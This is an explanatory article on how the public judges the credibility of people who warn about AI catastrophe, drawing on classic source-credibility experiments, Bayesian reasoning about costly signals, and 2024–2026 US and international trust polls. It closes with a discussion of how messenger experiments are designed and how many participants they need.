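# Credibility of messengers warning about AI catastrophe

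## How listeners judge the source of a warning

Warnings of AI catastrophe, meaning harm from AI on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control, come from prize-winning scientists, heads of AI companies, employees who resign from those companies, politicians, celebrities, self-taught writers and street protesters. Few listeners can check the technical case themselves, so much of the public argument is about whether the speakers know what they are talking about and whether they stand to gain. Psychologists have studied such judgements since at least the 1930s.

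Source credibility is usually divided into expertise, which is whether listeners think the speaker is in a position to know, and trustworthiness, which is whether they think the speaker would say what he or she knows. A psychology textbook from Macmillan, for example, describes a credible source as "someone who is both expert and trustworthy". A brake engineer at a car company has the expertise to judge a faulty brake, but customers may still doubt him because the company pays his salary. His neighbour has no stake in the company but doesn't know how the brake works.

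Credibility in this sense is the listener's judgment of the speaker, and people often confuse it with persuasive effect and evidential worth. Persuasive effect is how far a speaker changes what listeners believe. The messenger effect is the difference in their beliefs when the same message is attributed to different speakers. Evidential worth is how far a speaker's warning should move someone who reasons well, and it depends on how often such a speaker would give the warning if there were no danger. Pollsters can measure perceived credibility by asking people whom they trust, but measuring persuasion requires an experiment that keeps the message the same and changes the speaker's name. No survey measures evidential worth, because a whole population can trust an unreliable speaker.

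### The Yale experiment

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the classic experiment on the messenger effect. The two Yale psychologists gave students in an advanced history course a booklet of four short articles on questions then in the news: whether a practicable atomic-powered submarine could yet be built, the sale of antihistamines without a prescription, the blame for a steel shortage, and the future of cinemas in the age of television. They prepared two versions of each article, with an equal number of facts and much the same material but opposite conclusions. At the end of each article they named either a source that students trusted, such as J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, or one they distrusted, such as *Pravda*, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist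 Party.

The students did not know the purpose of the experiment. Five days before reading the booklets, they filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, which mixed the relevant questions with unrelated ones and asked them to rate the trustworthiness of a long list of authors and publications. The senior of the two experimenters then appeared as a guest lecturer, handed out the booklets, collected them and gave the class a second questionnaire. A third followed four weeks later, unannounced. Of the 223 students who took part at some stage, 61 attended all three sessions. They each read four articles, for a total of 244 readings.

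The table gives the net shift for each topic, which is the percentage of readings after which the student's opinion had moved towards the article's conclusion minus the percentage after which it had moved away. The four-week figures are the immediate shifts plus the later changes that Hovland and Weiss report.

| Topic | Trusted source (share rating it trustworthy) | Distrusted source (share rating it trustworthy) | Shift at once, trusted / distrusted | Shift after four weeks, trusted / distrusted |
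| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic submarines | Oppenheimer (93.7%) | *Pravda* (1.3%) | 36.0 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 13.9 |
| Steel shortage | Bulletin of a national planning board (80.9%) | Right-wing newspaper columnist (17.0%) | 22.9 / −3.8 | 11.5 / 11.6 |
| Antihistamines | Medical journal (94.7%) | Mass-circulation pictorial magazine (5.9%) | 22.6 / 13.3 | 16.1 / 20.0 |
| Cinemas | *Fortune* (89.2%) | Film-gossip columnist (21.2%) | 12.9 / 16.7 | 3.2 / 10.0 |
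| All topics | | | 23.0 / 6.6 | 12.3 / 14.0 |

Across all topics, a trusted source raised the immediate shift from 6.6% to 23.0%, a gap that chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. Each topic's row rests on only 25 to 36 readings per source and deserves less weight. Still, the cinema row is a useful caution, because four times as many students trusted *Fortune* as trusted the gossip columnist, yet she moved slightly more of them. Perhaps they thought that somebody who wrote about films for a living would know whether cinemas were closing, but Hovland and Weiss did not pursue the question.

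The students learned about as much from an article under a distrusted name as from the same article under a trusted one, getting 81.5% and 84.0% of the quiz questions right. But they were less likely to accept what a distrusted source said. Hovland and Weiss imagine such a reader thinking, "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". The name also affected how students judged the text. Among those who already held the article's view and saw a trusted name, 71.7% thought the facts justified the conclusion, compared with 36.7% of those who did not hold that view and saw a distrusted name.

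These results don't establish who was right about submarines. Some booklets attributed the article arguing that they were feasible to Oppenheimer, and others attributed the opposing article to him, though he had written neither. The students may have been sensible to follow a physicist on a question of physics, but his name gave them no information about which article was right.

### The sleeper effect

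Four weeks later the gap had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. Hovland had seen a similar pattern during the Second World War, when he studied army propaganda films with Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had watched a film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks than after five days. The researchers called this delayed gain the sleeper effect. They guessed that listeners discount an argument from a suspect speaker, but later remember the argument and forget who made it.

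Forgetting was too simple an explanation, because after four weeks more than half of the students in every group could still name the author of a given article. Hovland and Weiss proposed that the link between name and content weakens, so that a student thinking about submarines no longer thinks of *Pravda* unless something brings it up. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested the idea in 1953 by reminding some listeners of the speaker just before the delayed measurement. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, recalculated the results in standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison across studies. At first the trusted speaker was more persuasive than the distrusted one by 0.35. Three weeks later the difference was 0.75 among listeners who got the reminder and 0.02 among those who did not.

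*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) describes the effect as "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". In the paper's long series of experiments, it appeared mostly when readers learned of the bad source after reading the message. The researchers' explanation was that the message and the discrediting information push opinion in opposite directions, and that the influence of whichever comes second fades faster.

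The most thorough check is a meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín (2004). *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* pooled 72 sets of data in which people had read or heard a message along with some reason to doubt it. On average, these people became more persuaded over time by 0.08 standard deviations, but control groups, who had received no message, shifted by the same amount. So on average there was no absolute sleeper effect, which would be a rise larger than that in the control groups. There was a relative one, in which the influence of trusted speakers decayed (by 0.21) while that of distrusted speakers persisted, so the two converged.

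Stronger effects occurred only when the arguments were persuasive by themselves and the reason for doubt was strong enough to cancel them at first. It also helped if listeners were able and willing to think about the subject, and if the reason for doubt came after the arguments. In one of Pratkanis's experiments, with a text against the four-day working week, agreement later grew by 0.23 to 0.30 standard deviations when the discrediting note followed the text, and fell by 0.08 when the note came first.

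In the same pool of studies, messages from trusted sources persuaded people no better than messages with no source. Kumkale and Albarracín presume that readers consider an unnamed source credible unless told otherwise. If so, much of the messenger effect in this literature comes from distrusted speakers being less persuasive, and prestige adds little to an argument that people would have accepted anyway. Hovland and Weiss recognized that they could not settle this because they had no group that read the articles without a named source.

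If so, an attack on the motives of someone who warns about AI works best while people remember it, and opponents have reason to repeat it. Famous campaigners are an exception. Hovland and Weiss chose sources who could plausibly have taken either side, and they expected no sleeper effect when a speaker is so closely tied to a position that the subject itself brings the name to mind. The process may also work in reverse. *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators* (Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento, 2017) reported that weak arguments from a credible speaker can become more persuasive over time.

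### When the speaker matters most

Listeners rely more on who is speaking when they think less about the message. The best-known account of this is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about a message's content. People who are able and motivated to do this take what the model calls the central route. They judge the arguments, and any change of mind tends to last. People who lack the ability or the motivation take the peripheral route. They rely on cues that are easy to process, such as the speaker's credentials, the number of arguments or the apparent agreement of others, and any change of mind tends to fade.

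People can judge a message by its arguments or by the person giving it, and *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) found both in one experiment. Participants read a message from a likable or an unlikable person who gave either two arguments or six. Those who expected to discuss the subject at a later session, and so had reason to think about it, changed their opinions more when they got six arguments, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. Those who expected to discuss a different subject were influenced by likability. Likability is not the same as credibility, but both are easy to judge without following an argument.

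Kumkale and colleagues put numbers on the pattern for credibility itself. They searched the databases and the bibliographies of earlier reviews, including Wilson and Sherrell's of 1993 and Pornpitakpan's of 2004, for experiments that compared a credible with a non-credible source and measured opinions at least twice. Their average for the immediate effect was 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model, and it fell to 0.21 or 0.23 by the later measurement, about two weeks on in the typical study. An effect of 0.35 means roughly that the average person who got the trusted name ended up more persuaded than 64% of the people who got the distrusted one. This is a moderate effect, and the average hides a wide range:

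- Among people with no prior opinion and little or moderate knowledge of the subject, the effect was 0.75, which corresponds to about 77%.
- Among people with no prior opinion but a good deal of knowledge, it was 0.46.
- Among people who already had an opinion, it was 0.33 with little or moderate knowledge and 0.24 with a lot, and the difference between those two could easily be chance.

Repetition mattered in a similar way. Among people without a prior opinion, the effect was 0.78 when they encountered the message once and 0.53 when they encountered it several times. In the pooled data, people who could not or would not think hard relied on the source only if they were forming an opinion for the first time. Those who already had an opinion seem to have relied on that instead. This departs from the elaboration likelihood model on one point, since the model predicts that both groups will rely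 on the source.

The large effects also faded the most. By the later measurement, the effect of 0.75 had shrunk to 0.35 and the effect of 0.78 to 0.27, while the effect of messages without a source had shrunk by only 0.07.

These figures may not carry over to public debate. Kumkale and colleagues included only experiments in which participants saw one source as more credible than the other, and experimenters tend to choose extreme pairs, such as Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. The gap between a professor and a company head is narrower. Most of the experiments also date from the 1950s to the 1980s. On a familiar subject, a source label can have almost no effect on readers today. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (Lim and Schmälzle, 2023), telling young adults whether a machine or a person had written each of 30 short messages against vaping changed the average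 ratings by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

More credibility does not always mean more persuasion. Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, found that a highly credible source was sometimes more persuasive than a less credible one, sometimes less persuasive, and sometimes no different. They concluded that the listener's initial opinion has a lot to do with which of these happens. High credibility may reduce persuasion because people who already agree with a message come up with their own arguments for it when the speaker seems doubtful, but feel less need to when the speaker is, say, a Nobel laureate.

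People often hear warnings of AI catastrophe in circumstances that lead them to judge the warning mainly by who gives it. Few can answer the questions the argument depends on, such as whether a training method gives an AI system the goals its makers intended. Many come across the argument once, in passing, as a headline or a short clip, and the harm it describes lies at some unknown date in the future. It is reasonable for people in this position to go by the speaker, because they cannot check the argument themselves and need to know who can.

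Two things, however, weaken the source's influence. A threat to everyone's life is personally relevant to every listener, so anyone who takes it at all seriously has a motive to examine the arguments. People who hear about AI risk for months will also form their own opinions. If the pooled figures are a guide, a famous new messenger should then influence them between a third and a half as much as one did when the subject was new to them.

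### Speakers with something to gain

Perceived self-interest is the listener's belief that the speaker gains if people accept the message. It is the most common reason for doubting an expert's honesty, and its absence can make a speaker persuasive even when he has little else in his favor. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had a criminal argue either for or against his own interest on a question of law enforcement. According to the persuasion chapter of Rozenberg Quarterly's textbook *Being Human*, he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger enforcement, but much less so when he argued for the leniency from which he would profit. He could persuade listeners who did not think well of him in general, as long as they saw no selfish reason for his argument.

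Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken explained in 1978 how listeners judge whether a speaker is biased. Listeners use what they know of the speaker's situation to predict what the speaker will say, then notice whether the message fits. They may suspect a knowledge bias, meaning that the speaker's view of the facts is skewed, for instance by background or training. Or they may suspect a reporting bias, meaning that the speaker may see the facts well enough but is unwilling to state them, perhaps because of who is in the audience. In the experiment, students read a speech that took the environmental side in a dispute over pollution. Students who had expected the business side, because of what they knew about the speaker or his audience, thought him less biased and moved further towards his view. Counter-stereotypical messengers, whose group or past positions would lead listeners to expect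 the opposite message, are persuasive because listeners make the same inference about them.

The common charges against people who warn about AI allege one of these two biases. Critics allege a knowledge bias when they say that a researcher sees doom everywhere after years among like-minded worriers. They allege a reporting bias when they say that a company head talks of danger to make his product sound powerful. Proof of sincerity answers only the second charge, since people with a skewed view of the facts are usually sincere.

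Expertise does not offset a stake in the outcome, and it can make matters worse. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked people to value used cars from the guide price and from the estimates of others who had examined the car. These others varied in mechanical skill, and they were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral. The bias of a skilled mechanic affected the valuations more than the bias of an unskilled one. Birnbaum and Stegner explain this with a model in which the listener first corrects a source's estimate for bias and then gives the corrected figure a weight. In a simple version of it,

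judgement = (w₀ × s₀ + w × (s − b)) / (w₀ + w)

where s₀ is what the listener thought before, s is the source's estimate, b is the correction for bias, and w₀ and w are the weights. Suppose the listener knocks $200 off whatever the seller's friend says. If the friend's estimate weighs as much as the listener's own, the correction lowers the final judgement by $100. If the friend is a good mechanic and weighs three times as much, it lowers it by $150.

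Adjusting for self-interest is harder with the head of an AI company than with a used-car seller, because the listener must first decide whether it leads the speaker to overstate or understate the danger. An AI executive has a motive to play danger down, since frightened customers and governments are bad for business, and a motive to play it up, since a dangerous product sounds capable. Two listeners who agree that the speaker is both expert and self-interested can therefore disagree about whether the danger is greater or smaller than the warning suggests.

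### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists approach the same problem from the speaker's side. Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. It can still inform when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when a stranger points out that you have left your headlights on, but it informs less as their interests diverge. A costly signal is a statement or act that brings the speaker a loss, and a greater loss if the speaker does not believe the claim behind it. That difference is why the signal is informative. Any employee who gives up a well-paid job loses income, but one who thinks the company endangers the world also gets to stop contributing to the danger.

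Probability theory gives a way to compare the two. The likelihood ratio of a warning is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not:

likelihood ratio = P(warning, if the danger is real) / P(warning, if it is not)

A listener updates by multiplying the odds that he gave the danger beforehand by this ratio:

odds after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio

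In an example with invented numbers, a listener starts with a 10% belief that AI poses a real danger of catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9. The head of an AI company then gives a public warning. The listener thinks this person would give one with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.4 if it were not, since warnings also bring publicity. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 9 and the belief rises to about 14%.

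Suppose instead that a given employee of the company resigns in protest. The listener thinks this employee had a 0.5% chance of doing so if the danger is real and a 0.05% chance if it is not. The resignation is 10 times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds become 10 to 9 and the listener's belief rises to about 53%.

The employee's resignation should count for more than the company head's statement, even though the resignation had a chance of one in 200 and the statement was more likely than not. Only the ratio of the probabilities matters, not their size. Their size does matter when no warning comes. If the company head says nothing, the ratio is 0.4 to 0.6 and the listener's belief should fall from 10% to about 7%. If the employee stays in the job, the belief hardly changes, because employees almost always stay.

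Expertise and trustworthiness both affect the ratio. If a listener decides that the company head would warn just as readily without any danger, because warnings attract investors, the 0.4 becomes 0.6 and the ratio becomes 1. In this extreme case of reporting bias, the warning should not change the listener's belief, however much the speaker knows. Resigning at a real sacrifice largely removes that suspicion, which is why the employee's ratio is so much higher, but it does not remove knowledge bias. Suppose the company tends to hire people who were already worried about AI, so that the probability of this employee resigning when there is no danger is 0.25% rather than 0.05%. The ratio drops from 10 to 2, and the resignation raises the listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to only about 18%.

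## Whom the public trusts to speak about AI risk

Americans trust universities more than AI companies to handle AI, though they don't trust either very much. On 6 May 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,048 US adults which institutions and people they trusted to use AI responsibly. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results as net trust, the share who trust an institution minus the share who don't. Schools and universities scored −3 and AI companies −14. News organizations (−22), Hollywood (−27) and the federal government (−28) scored lower. Only the respondents' friends (+5), their families (+7) and the respondents themselves (+16) had positive scores. AI companies scored +11 among people earning $100,000 or more and −22 among those earning less than $50,000.

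Most polls on the subject ask whom people trust to build, use or regulate AI. Few ask whom people would believe about its dangers, and the wording can change the answer a good deal. Morning Consult asks people whether they trust particular brands to "do the right thing". In April 2026 ten leading AI brands averaged +8.5 on that question, but a few weeks later Morning Consult's respondents gave "AI companies" a negative score. Many people have no view of the brands. In March and April, 73% had no opinion of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

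On 17–23 February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Answers ranged from "a great deal" to "none", with a "not sure" option. According to The Next Web (2026), 59% had little or no confidence. On a parallel question about the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively, the figure was 67%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which covers businesses in general, including those that only use AI, reports that 27% of Americans trust them "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%.

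Despite low public confidence in the government, many people want it to do more to regulate AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 US adults surveyed in June and July 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much. A politician who warns about AI is therefore likely to find many listeners who agree that something should be done but doubt that he will do it well.

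### How AI scientists compare with other scientists

The most detailed study of how the public sees the academic side is by Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. They asked national samples of US adults to rate scientists on 13 items, which fall into five dimensions:

- Credibility is whether scientists are competent and trustworthy and share the respondent's values.
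- Prudence is whether they avoid cutting corners, feeling superior and creating unintended consequences.
- Unbiasedness is whether their conclusions are free of bias, and whether they can overcome the biases they have.
- Self-correction is whether the field catches mistakes, takes responsibility for them and prevents fraud.
- Benefit is whether the research helps the country and people like the respondent.

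Each item has a five-point scale, with higher scores more favorable to the scientists. Respondents rated AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555 people) and again in February 2025 (1,716 people). A separate sample of 1,538 people rated climate scientists in November 2023. The table gives the average scores on eight of the items.

| Item (dimension) | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
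| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent (credibility) | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy (credibility) | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values (credibility) | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences (prudence) | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Don't cut corners (prudence) | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Unbiased in their own area (unbiasedness) | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Benefit people like me (benefit) | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
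| Mistakes get caught (self-correction) | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

On all items combined, AI scientists scored significantly lower than climate scientists and scientists in general, who did not differ significantly from each other. Ratings of AI scientists barely changed between 2024 and 2025, even though more Americans had started to use AI. Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the poor ratings are more than a passing reaction to a new technology.

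They attribute the gap mainly to the item on unintended consequences, on which AI scientists scored lowest in both years. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* gives the wording for science in general: "Science creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones". 36% of people agreed and 29% disagreed. Worry about AI is more widespread. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 US adults whether using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences, and 69.5% agreed at least somewhat (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The two questions differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

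Low prudence is only part of the explanation. AI scientists scored 0.66 lower than climate scientists on unintended consequences, 0.65 lower on trustworthiness and 0.64 lower on shared values. Compared with scientists in general, the gap on trustworthiness (0.59) was larger than the one on unintended consequences (0.52). These two groups hardly differed on the rest of the prudence dimension, and people thought AI scientists were about as likely as other scientists to cut corners or feel superior. People had much more doubt about whether the work would turn out well and whether the people doing it were honest than about their competence, where the gap was 0.26.

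Some of this suspicion may apply to science in general. *The Immoral Landscape?* describes experiments in which participants thought that scientists, more than any comparison group, valued knowledge and exploration above morality. Participants saw scientists as potentially more dangerous than others, though they did not dislike them or think them bad people. This impression may well be strongest for a fast-moving field whose products people encounter every day.

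Political ideology explains little of the suspicion of AI scientists. In 2025, liberals rated them only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with gaps of 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. "AI has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet," Walter said in a release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. But his data end in February 2025, and trust in AI brands has since begun to split by party. Laughlin reports that net trust among Democrats fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while among Republicans it stayed near 18.

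### A scientist who warns about the field

People who believe that AI researchers cause harm unintentionally have a reason to doubt any particular researcher's judgement. But the same belief makes that researcher's warning more plausible, since such warnings are usually about unintended harm.

In Birnbaum and Stegner's model, a listener averages a speaker's estimate with his own earlier view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and gives a scientist's estimate the same weight as his own. If the scientist says 50%, the listener moves to 30%. A second listener distrusts AI researchers, and for that reason already puts the chance at 30%. She gives the scientist's estimate half the weight of her own, so she moves to about 37%. The warning changes her estimate by 7 points and the first listener's by 20, but she is still the more worried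 of the two. A poll taken afterward would find that the listener who distrusts the scientist agrees more with the scientist's estimate.

The warning may also change what listeners think of the scientist. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) found that messages about the scientific consensus on climate change shape people's views of climate scientists as well as of the climate. A researcher who calls her own field dangerous might gain credibility, as speakers do when they argue against their own interest. Walter and colleagues can't settle this, because they asked about AI scientists as a group, and most respondents probably pictured the people who build the systems.

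Many scientists worry that they will lose credibility if they recommend a policy. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, cites research in which scientists could campaign for widely accepted measures, such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions, without harming their credibility with the public. This did not hold for every measure, and it is unclear whether the public would accept a pause in AI development as readily.

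### Whom people would ask for guidance

A survey for the Future of Life Institute comes closest to measuring whom people would believe about the danger. The consultancy Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and asked whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 69% chose either AI researchers at universities or non-profits, or international bodies. Far fewer chose AI companies or their leaders. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists the most trusted sources as university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents trusted nobody.

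The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its interview may have slightly raised trust in AI researchers. Respondents read that "many AI researchers believe" superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. The question about trust comes last in the published slides, and if the interviewers also asked it last, respondents had just seen AI researchers presented as experts on the danger. The basic order is still believable because Morning Consult also found universities ahead of AI companies. The institute's summary also cites a Pew figure from April 2025, when 59% had little or no confidence in companies, the same share as in 2026.

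Distrust of every source was most common among people who had never used AI (35%), but it was also high among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects (30%) and those who did well on a quiz about what AI can currently do (26%). People who trust no source may therefore still believe there is a danger, and some are more worried than average.

People who did badly on the quiz trusted university researchers, non-profit researchers, and AI company executives and engineers equally. In the older experiments, a credible source had the most influence on listeners who knew little and had no opinion yet. On AI, however, many such listeners don't see a professor as more credible than a company engineer.

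People don't get most of their information about AI from the sources they trust most. In the institute's survey, the leading sources of information about AI were social media, traditional news and science communicators. Morning Consult's respondents gave social media platforms a net score of −23 for responsible use of AI, about the same as news organizations. So a professor's warning will often reach the public through a channel many people distrust.

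None of these surveys covers employees who resign in protest, self-taught writers or street protesters. Hollywood's score of −27 is weak evidence of whether people would listen to an actor about AI risk.

### Named executives and the question of sincerity

In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine industry figures to act responsibly on AI. A majority distrusted each of the nine, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, was the most distrusted, at 81%, followed by its chairman, Peter Thiel, at 79%. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were both at 75%. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX were all at around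 70%. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the least distrusted, at 65%.

News reports differ on how many people distrust Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Gizmodo puts the share at about 75% and TechRadar at about 70%. TechSpot reports that 31% trusted him, making him the second most trusted of the nine people rated. If everyone answered either trust or distrust, 69% distrusted him, which fits TechRadar's figure.

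Nadella's 35% trust and 65% distrust add up to 100%, so everyone seems to have given one of two answers, which makes the scores hard to interpret. Nearly three quarters of US adults had no opinion of Anthropic a few months earlier, so many of the young people who "distrusted" Amodei may have been reacting to the words "Anthropic CEO" rather than to anything he had done. Amodei is well known within the industry for warning about AI, yet he scored the same as Pichai. The poll doesn't show whether his warnings failed to increase trust in him or whether few respondents had heard them. It also covers only young adults, who trust AI businesses less than older people do in Gallup's data.

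A month later Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 US adults in a four-day online poll ending on 20 September, with a margin of error of 3 points. By then major AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown and more oversight, and 69% of respondents had followed that news. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, the Reuters story as carried by The Straits Times, reports that 73% thought the companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. Many lacked confidence in the companies' ability to regulate themselves, though the story gives no percentage, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

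In the same Ipsos poll, 55% said that slowing down AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Since 73% and 55% add up to 128%, at least 28% of respondents must have thought both that the companies were doing too little and that the slowdown they were asking for would be good. The poll doesn't show whether the companies persuaded any of these people, as many may have wanted a slowdown all along.

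None of these pollsters asked whether people think a company's warnings are sincere. The closest evidence comes from May 2026, when Morning Consult showed respondents 32 statements about US AI companies. Only 13% agreed that the companies "are sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products", and 12% agreed that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. These low figures make distrust look more common than it was. Only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% endorsed neither statement about the leaders.

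In the poll, 33% of respondents agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks. The poll included no statement that the companies exaggerate the risks, so it can't show which suspicion is more common. This is a serious gap because listeners correct for an executive's self-interest differently depending on which they suspect.

In a YouGov poll on 13–15 May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 US adults whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes. 78% said yes to "give themselves more power" and 71% to making scientific and medical advances. Evidently many people see the companies as both self-interested and useful.

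### Trust outside the United States

Americans are more suspicious of AI than most of the world. Morning Consult measured net trust in OpenAI's ChatGPT at 18 in the United States, compared with 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India and 56 in Brazil. Trust was even lower in Britain (11), Australia (7) and Canada (3). According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI, while people in North America and Europe are more skeptical.

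These ratings measure trust in a product and in regulators, which is not the same as trust in a person who warns. They do suggest that the American findings won't apply well in other countries. If people in India trust ChatGPT, they may also be willing to listen to its maker when Canadians would not. The ratings don't show whether they would then believe the company's warnings or its reassurances.

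### What stated trust can predict

Trust polls are reasonably useful for predicting which speakers people will doubt, but not how much a speaker will change people's minds. In the Yale experiment, the gossip columnist changed the minds of slightly more students than *Fortune* did, although students trusted *Fortune* far more.

Even where trust and opinion are correlated, the correlation is weaker for AI than for other sciences. Walter and colleagues tested how well the five dimensions, together with ideology, predicted support for federal research funding. These factors accounted for 61% of the variation between respondents for climate science, 46% for science in general in 2025, and only 20% for AI. The best predictor for AI was whether people thought the research was beneficial, which had about twice the weight of the scientists' credibility. Supporting funding is different from believing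 a warning, and a correlation can't show that trust causes either. But if people's views of AI scientists only weakly predict support for funding, they may also only weakly predict whether people would accept the scientists' forecasts.

Another problem with polls is that they ask people to think about the speaker, which people may not do when they come across an argument in the news. Polls also don't measure how the message itself affects trust, which matters most when the speaker says something listeners didn't expect.

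The polls are probably most useful for identifying the messengers people trust least, since in the pooled experiments distrust weakened a message more than prestige strengthened it. If AI is similar, a professor's name should add little to a warning, while a technology company's name should make it noticeably less convincing.

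## Experiments that change who delivers the message

To measure how much the messenger affects a warning of AI catastrophe, researchers would randomly assign readers to see the same warning under different speakers' names, then ask everyone how likely the danger is. Random assignment would make the groups alike on average, so any difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the name. Hovland and Weiss ran a similar experiment on atomic submarines in 1951. Nobody appears to have published one on AI catastrophe.

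A thorough experiment would include a group that reads the warning without any name, which the Yale experiment lacked, and a group that reads no warning, to show the effect of the warning itself. Afterward, researchers would ask readers who the speaker was, to check that they had noticed the name. They would also ask what readers thought of the danger as well as the speaker.

A few studies from 2022 to 2026 come close to this design. Some compare sources in a suitable way but cover a different subject or measure a different outcome. Others are about AI catastrophe but change the text along with the speaker.

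### How many readers a test needs

An experiment that finds no difference between two speakers may simply have had too few readers. For a comparison of two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2 / n)

Here n is the number of people in each group, and the result is in standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives researchers an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The smallest detectable difference is 0.56 with 50 people in each group and 0.20 with 394. To detect a difference half as large, researchers need four times as many people.

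In the older experiments that Kumkale and colleagues pooled, the immediate effect of changing the messenger averaged 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that size takes about 90 to 130 readers per speaker. Those experiments mostly compared speakers at opposite extremes of credibility, so a test of AI warnings should be able to detect an effect of 0.2 or less.

### Six sources on Weibo

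*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes the experiment with the widest range of speakers, conducted in April 2026 with 635 Chinese adults from an online panel. Each participant looked for 40 seconds at a mock post from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform, that described a risk of AI. The source was an AI, scientists, the government, an AI company, a traditional news outlet or a science "key opinion leader", the Chinese term for an influencer with a following in some field. The risk was either visible or invisible, and each participant was randomly assigned one of the 12 combinations of source and risk type.

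Participants rated their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing the post. Zhang also measured how credible they found the information and how much they feared AI. These outcomes are closely related to belief that AI could kill everyone, but they don't measure it directly, since someone can fear AI more after reading about fraud or surveillance without holding that belief.

Zhang has released the raw answers and mentions a manuscript, but the results do not appear to be published, so it is not yet known how the six sources compared. With 635 people across six sources, or about 106 each, the study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.39 standard deviations or more. If scientists and news outlets differ by 0.2, it would miss the difference about two times in three. Within one kind of risk, there are only 53 people per source, and the threshold rises to 0.54.

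Six sources also make 15 possible pairs. If Zhang tests them all at the usual 5% level, there is a good chance that at least one pair will appear to differ by luck. Correcting for this raises the threshold for any one pair to about 0.52. A large gap, such as one between scientists and AI companies, would be believable, but we could conclude little from a finding of no difference.

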